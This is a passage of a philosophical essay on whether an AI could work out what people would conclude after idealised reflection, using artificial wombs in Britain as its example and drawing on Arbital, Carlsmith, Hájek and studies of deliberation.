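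The designers of an AI don't have to accept the Jesuits' idea of freedom. If Britons' minds and circumstances determine how a particular debate would go, those facts provide the grounds that Adams asks for. If the debate would also depend partly on chance, those facts support only a claim about what Britons would probably conclude.

### A calculation that nobody runs

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* offers a way to avoid relying on events that never happen. It treats "What is right?" as a question about the output of a very complicated logical function that extrapolates from a person's present mind. Two enormous numbers have a definite product even if nobody ever multiplies them. Similarly, if "what Britons would conclude" means the output of an exactly specified calculation on their present minds, there is an answer whether or not anyone runs the calculation or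 holds the debate. The specification could include a fixed list of random numbers to stand in for chance.

This answers Adams's objection, but only once somebody has chosen the calculation. That choice matters because the calculation has to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a pattern of spinning pixels that hacks the brain. Arbital proposes drawing that line using conditions that people would themselves endorse. But people disagree about what should be allowed to persuade them, and most have never thought about it. Yudkowsky expects that if a hunter-gatherer learned enough to program an AI, he would probably build different AIs in different possible futures.

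### Objections to ideal judges

Philosophers had already found problems with ideal judgment for a single person. On *full information* accounts, what is good for someone is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they picture them. A film of a difficult birth and a table of injury rates might convey the same risk but could lead people to want different things. If both presentations are accurate, the facts don't determine which one the ideal judge should see.

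David Sobel (1994) argued that knowing what one life is like can prevent a person from knowing what another is like. To compare two lives fairly, a person might need to experience both. But someone who has lived in a modern city can't then find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known anything else. Erasing her memory of the first life might let her experience the second, but she would have to remember both to compare them. Connie Rosati (1995) added that how people appreciate an experience depends on their personality, and no one person could combine all those personalities. Even if someone could change enough to take in every point of view, it isn't clear why her wishes should have authority over the person she used to be.

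Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, extends the last worry by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It can't explain why, except to say that the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he understands. He would by definition agree with the other version if he became it, but he can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong, and he doubts that the question has an answer.

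Carlsmith's simpler examples concern what counts as an improvement. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no false statements or errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. She could regard reading it as learning or as brainwashing, but after reading it she would be sure it was learning. Her conclusions might also depend on the order in which she reads books and on whether she is calm or angry when she decides. Philosophers tend to prefer a "cool hour", but he notes that the facts don't require this.

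Letting the person choose her own method of reflection may not solve the problem, because her present wishes about method may conflict, just as her other wishes do, or she may choose a method that would lock in her mistakes. Asking which method she would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because the answer depends on how she reflects. Her endorsing the method afterwards is not enough either, since a skilled brainwasher could also get her to endorse his method.

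### When people do deliberate

These worries matter only if careful thought sometimes fails to overcome the effects of order and mood. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this on professional philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). Participants judged pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma of the best-known pair, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In the other, they can do so by pushing a man into its path. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing the man.

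The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and the public. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, even though they had all considered the same cases by then. In a second study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and think about other ways of describing the dilemma. Neither the pause nor expertise on the issue reduced the effect. But a short pause is far from ideal reflection, and someone who thought about these cases for years would meet them in many orders.

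Discussion can itself change what people conclude. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, the Boulder participants were more liberal in their private answers and the Colorado Springs participants were more conservative. Opinions had become more alike within most groups and further apart between the two cities.

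That drift poorly predicted what the state eventually decided. In 2024 about 64 per cent of Colorado's voters chose to remove a ban on same-sex marriage from the state constitution. Other discussions have had the opposite effect. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues gathered 523 American voters, put them in politically mixed groups with moderators and gave them balanced briefing papers. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. The effect of discussion seems to depend partly on who takes part, so the designer of an imaginary debate would also have to choose the participants.

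### Would a probability be enough?

Hájek argues in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* for basing counterfactuals on conditional chances instead of the most similar worlds. An untossed coin can have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads if someone tosses it, even if there is no fact about how it would have landed. The AI could therefore predict only that Britons would have had, say, a 60 per cent chance of approving of artificial wombs. It could test its skill by letting real debates go ahead on a random sample of options and checking whether about 60 per cent of its 60 per cent forecasts came true.

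But the probability depends on what sort of debate the AI assumes. Suppose approval has a 90 per cent chance if the debate opens with women who have lost pregnancies, and a 30 per cent chance if it opens with fears about companies growing babies. The overall chance is 60 per cent if the two openings are equally likely, but 42 per cent if the first is used in only one debate in five. For an ordinary debate, set off by publishing the design, the state of British politics might determine how likely each opening is. An ideal debate, in which everybody knows everything and thinks for a thousand years, would never begin on its own, so there is no such evidence and somebody has to choose how likely each opening is.

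The AI also needs a rule for acting on the probability. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons people today couldn't understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the world's cheesecakes, but perhaps not to encourage everyone to eat them. By similar reasoning, a 60 per cent chance of approval wouldn't justify building artificial wombs everywhere, but it would be a strong reason not to destroy the only design.

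### Acting only where every reasonable method agrees

A more cautious AI would act only on conclusions that every reasonable kind of reflection supports. This resembles Stalnaker's test for the untossed coin. Arbital describes a similar rule for disagreements between people. If their extrapolated wishes agree about avoiding extinction but not about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent extinction and not interfere with the toppings. Carlsmith also thinks it unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so some conclusions may be safe even if the rest are unsettled.

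Almost any sensible method would forbid forcing women to use artificial wombs, or releasing a version that injured most of the babies. Many methods would probably permit their use for babies born too early to survive otherwise. These methods would be much less likely to agree on whether healthy women should be able to use them to avoid pregnancy altogether. The AI would then leave that question to Britons and keep the design, which seems better than destroying it because of a guess.

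This approach still requires someone to decide which methods are reasonable. A list of only the methods that secular academics like will produce more agreement than one that also includes reflection guided by scripture. The more methods the list includes, the less the AI can do. Leaving a question alone also has drawbacks, since women for whom pregnancy is dangerous would have to keep risking it while they waited.

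### Choosing a method and accepting its result

People already accept verdicts that depend on the rules for reaching them. Italy's ban on donated eggs and sperm survived its referendum because too few people voted. Parliament could specify how an AI should simulate a citizens' assembly on artificial wombs, including how to select the members, what they would read and how large a majority they would need. There would then be a fact about the result even if nobody ran the simulation.

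Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks people can choose to defer to an imagined process of reflection, but that in doing so they partly create their values instead of discovering them. If he is right, Parliament would be deciding about artificial wombs when it chose the rules, and it shouldn't describe the result simply as what Britons would have wanted.

The rules can also go badly wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Arbital discusses a proposal to settle disagreements by bargaining, in which a person chosen at random decides everything if the talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people would use that power to create a world 100 times as bad for everyone else as a good outcome would be good. If a good outcome is worth 1, the others can expect

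$$0.99\times 1-0.01\times 100=-0.01$$

from a breakdown. They would do better to accept a deal worth nothing to them, so the 1 per cent could demand almost everything. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the problem, and says that anyone who can't reliably see it isn't fit to carry out CEV.

Parliament could reduce the danger by asking what Britons would think after another ten years of peaceful discussion, rather than what beings with unlimited knowledge would think. People would find the answer easier to understand, and could use it to decide whether and how to reflect further.

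### Does reflection lead to the same place?

If reflection on artificial wombs ended in the same verdict from most starting points, it would matter much less which method the AI used. Moral argument theory predicts this convergence when one side has an argument advantage, and the Music Lab groups slowly converged too. But the effects of order on philosophers suggest that expertise doesn't guarantee convergence. None of this evidence comes from reflection that lasted decades.

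Some people would act as if reflection would lead everyone to the same conclusion because they think they lose nothing if it wouldn't, since no outcome would then be more correct than another. That may make sense for someone with no settled view on artificial wombs. But a woman who is already sure that nobody should be able to forbid them could lose something she cares about if she defers to a method that reaches a different conclusion.

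Convergence would show that there was a fact about what people would conclude, but not that they should want to reach that conclusion. Carlsmith imagines people who try a machine that produces bliss and then consider time in it the highest good. If every path of reflection included trying the machine, every path might lead to that view, even for people who now care about other things.

Researchers could test for convergence on a modest scale by recruiting 20 separate citizens' assemblies on artificial wombs, giving them all the same evidence in different orders, and letting each deliberate for a year without contact with the others. If all 20 reached the same verdict, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 14 per cent of such assemblies would dissent. If ten approved and ten refused, an AI that claimed to know what such an assembly would conclude would be in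 little better position than Tweedledee and Tweedledum in an example from Stalnaker that Hájek quotes. Someone runs off with a coin, and the two argue over how it would have landed.
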